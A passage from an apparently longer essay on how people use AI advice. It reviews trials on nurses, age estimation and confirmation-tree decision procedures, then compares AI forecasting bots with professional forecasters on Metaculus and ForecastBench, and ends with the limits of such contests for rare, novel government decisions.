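Evidence from real hospitals is more encouraging. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes a randomised trial of CONCERN, a system that calculates hourly risk scores from how often and when nurses check on their patients. One of its developers credits it with faster interventions and better outcomes. CONCERN relays the nurses' own suspicions to the rest of the team, so it may be less likely to lead a nurse to abandon a correct judgement. A trial on working wards also includes good and bad predictions in their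 natural proportions, which the Ohio State experiment did not attempt to do. However, an average outcome doesn't show what happened to the patients CONCERN misjudged.

### Knowing how good one's own judgement is

The benefit of advice also depends on who receives it. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 of the participants also saw an AI system's estimate. The researchers told them that the system was better than the average person but worse than the best, and paid bonuses that rewarded honest estimates. Participants received no feedback on their estimates.

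People without AI help classified 65.5% of the photographs correctly, and AI help raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points. But 68% of those who had help did worse than they would have by copying the AI every time.

Some of the variation came from how well people knew their own ability. For each person, the researchers calculated

miscalibration = | average confidence − share of correct answers |

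Someone who is 80% confident on average but right 65% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points. People working alone were overconfident by 10.6 points on average.

People with low ability who knew it gained the most from AI help. The estimated gain was almost 10 points for someone one standard deviation below average in ability and one above average in calibration, but only about 2.7 points for someone with high ability and poor calibration. Overconfident people lost more when the AI was right, presumably because they overruled it, and underconfident people lost more when it was wrong.

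Caplin and colleagues cite evidence that training can improve calibration, sometimes in less than an hour. This training is easier to apply to frequent tasks than to major policy decisions, because people usually learn how accurate they are by comparing their judgements with outcomes, and major policy decisions provide fewer outcomes to compare.

The experiment also favored the AI because the researchers chose photographs on which its stated confidence matched its accuracy, so participants could expect a 90% estimate to be right about 90% of the time. That match may not hold for other kinds of cases, so even a person who knew their own limits perfectly would still need to know the system's limits in the new setting.

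### Telling good advice from bad

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten data sets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The AI systems were right 77% of the time.

The researchers compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure they call a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and the AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's advice, breaks the tie. The researchers calculated the procedure's results by combining the AI's answers with answers that people had already given without help, rather than testing it live.

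The procedure was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. The table shows how the two approaches settled disagreements.

| | People who received the AI's advice | Independent second person |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Sided with the AI when it was wrong | 20% | 53% |

People who received advice mostly kept their original answer, whether or not the AI was right. Berger and colleagues measure how well people discriminate between good and bad advice with a formula from signal detection theory:

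d′ = z(share of good advice accepted) − z(share of bad advice accepted)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means people accept good and bad advice equally often. The averages in the table give a d′ of −0.41 − (−0.84), or about 0.43, so people could distinguish good advice from bad, but only slightly.

In the previous section, the dam operators rejected 90% of dangerous recommendations and half of the good ones, which raised the break-even share of dangerous months from 0.1% to about 0.5%. At the rates in the table, the break-even share would rise only to about 0.17%. The 90% assumption now looks optimistic, though operators with years of experience at one dam might do better than the table suggests.

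The nurses seem to have trusted the AI too much, while the people in these data sets trusted it too little. One likely reason is that people in several of the data sets gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and so had a position to defend, whereas the Ohio State participants saw the AI's estimate alongside the patient's data. Both groups had trouble recognising which advice was wrong.

Explanations did not reliably solve this problem. Across four of the data sets, the AI explained its answer in 16 versions, and the confirmation tree was still more accurate in 11 of them. It was less accurate in three, all of which involved spotting fake hotel reviews. Unaided people judged only 51% of those reviews correctly, so having a person break ties was little better than chance.

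Independent judgement reduced accuracy when the AI was wrong. On those cases the confirmation tree was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, whereas it was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right. People and AI systems tend to find the same cases hard, so the second person often repeated the AI's mistake. If these two figures held elsewhere, the procedure would do better than ordinary advice only where the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. An AI can easily be that accurate on familiar cases, but in a novel situation nobody may know whether it is.

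The procedure also requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, which is a lot of extra work for a busy hospital but little for a government making one major decision. It keeps people in practice too, because someone judges every case without help.

Another proposal is to have the AI give advice less often. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, designed an adviser that withholds advice when it is unlikely to help the particular expert using it. They argue that a less accurate model may be the better adviser if it is strong where the expert is weak. Their results come from real data combined with simulated behaviour. The method needs a record of the expert's past decisions and of how the expert responds to advice, so it suits a radiologist much better than a minister facing a war for the first time.

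### How AI forecasters compare with professionals

Forecasting contests avoid two common problems with tests of AI. A model cannot have memorised the answers, because nobody knows them when forecasters submit their predictions, and organisers can check the predictions against what happened within months.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus that is open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). An individual ranking depends partly on luck, particularly in a large field. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August one AI system was first with 661 points, people were second and third with 621 and 588, and two more AI systems were just behind.

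Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison, called FutureEval, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The organisers choose the bots by their results on separate questions, so that luck on the shared questions doesn't affect who gets into the team. For a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes,

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

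If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities that it wouldn't. Suppose the bots forecast a 70% chance of the event and the professionals 60%. The bots score about +15 if it happens and −29 if it doesn't. The average score has changed a great deal since 2024.

| Round | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
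| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.1 |

A score of −20 means that when the professionals gave the actual outcome a 50% probability, the bots typically gave it about 41%. With a score of −0.26, the bots' figure would be 49.9%. The summer figures come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and the interval in the last row is derived from his p-value of 0.935. The interval is wide enough that either team could really be several points better than the other.

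In the spring round, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. In the summer, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Choosing the right bots mattered, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports similar results from a separate benchmark, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. But ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for some questions. In a pseudonymous analysis, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of 527 entrants, including the superforecasters, demonstrably beat that price. Anyone could have matched them on those questions by copying the price, but most government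 decisions have no such price to copy.

### What the contests do not score

The FutureEval questions cover subjects from elections to pandemics, and typical ones ask how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter or what petrol will cost in April. ForecastBench has similar questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* contrasts these with the novel geopolitical scenarios and problems with little data that the firm's clients bring to it. The firm sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the distinction is fair, because a question about July temperatures has more than a century of precedents.

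The spring analysis breaks the results down by question format, not by the event's probability or severity. Even if it did, a round of about 100 questions would provide very little evidence about how well forecasters judge improbable events. Suppose 99 questions each concern a different disaster with a true probability of 1 in 1,000. One forecaster says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 10,000. The second forecaster has understated every risk tenfold but gets a slightly better score unless a disaster occurs, and there is a 91% chance that none does.

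Bots also avoid penalties for their worst numerical forecasts, because Metaculus' software rejects any that put almost no probability inside the range it allows. People cannot enter such forecasts either, which keeps the contest fair, but an AI adviser in ordinary use would have no such filter. In a survey after the spring round, some bot makers named edge cases and misread question rules as a cause of catastrophic misses.

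Decisions also call for conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if something else happens first. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, and argues that the task is to learn how this success declines on other kinds. His first example is a conditional forecast of how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. A government considering sanctions needs one forecast of what will happen if it imposes them and another of what will happen if it doesn't, but it can check only the forecast for the option it chooses.

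### From frequent questions to a single decision

Some forecasting skill probably carries over to unfamiliar questions. Good forecasters look up how often similar events have happened, search for recent news and avoid overconfidence, and these habits help there too. The FutureEval bots forecast events that had not yet happened, across many subjects. A system that matched professionals on such a range of questions is unlikely to be useless on a new one.

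Low cost may matter as much as accuracy. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. With cheap forecasts, a ministry could break a decision about sanctions into dozens of smaller questions that resolve within a month or two, such as whether a particular bank will stop processing payments. The results would give the ministry some evidence of how well the AI adviser understands the subject before it had to commit. They would not test the largest judgement, which is how the smaller answers combine.

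A good forecast also has to improve the reader's decision, which the contests do not measure. The experiments with nurses, photographs and medical images do measure this, but they mostly used narrow systems that are now old, such as the age-guessing system from 2018. A leading model of late 2026 can answer questions, present its evidence and argue with the user. These experiments do not show whether that would help people catch its mistakes or make the mistakes more persuasive. Better models will also be wrong less often, which gives users fewer chances to learn to recognize mistakes.

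The most useful trial not yet run would give current models to experienced decision-makers in realistic exercises, with some cases chosen because they are rare or novel. Some participants would record their own judgement before seeing the advice and others afterwards. The researchers would report results separately for good and bad advice, as Morey and colleagues did. They can plant bad advice and measure how often people catch it, since waiting for it to occur naturally would take far too many cases.

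Such a trial could estimate how much damage a mistake would do once it reached the decision-maker, but not how often the adviser would make one in a real crisis. To estimate that, forecasters would need to record probabilities for thousands of improbable events over many years, including conditional forecasts for the options that governments consider. Even with a very large collection of forecasts, finding out whether a probability of 1 in 1,000 should have been 1 in 100 would take so long that the models that made the forecasts would be long out of date.
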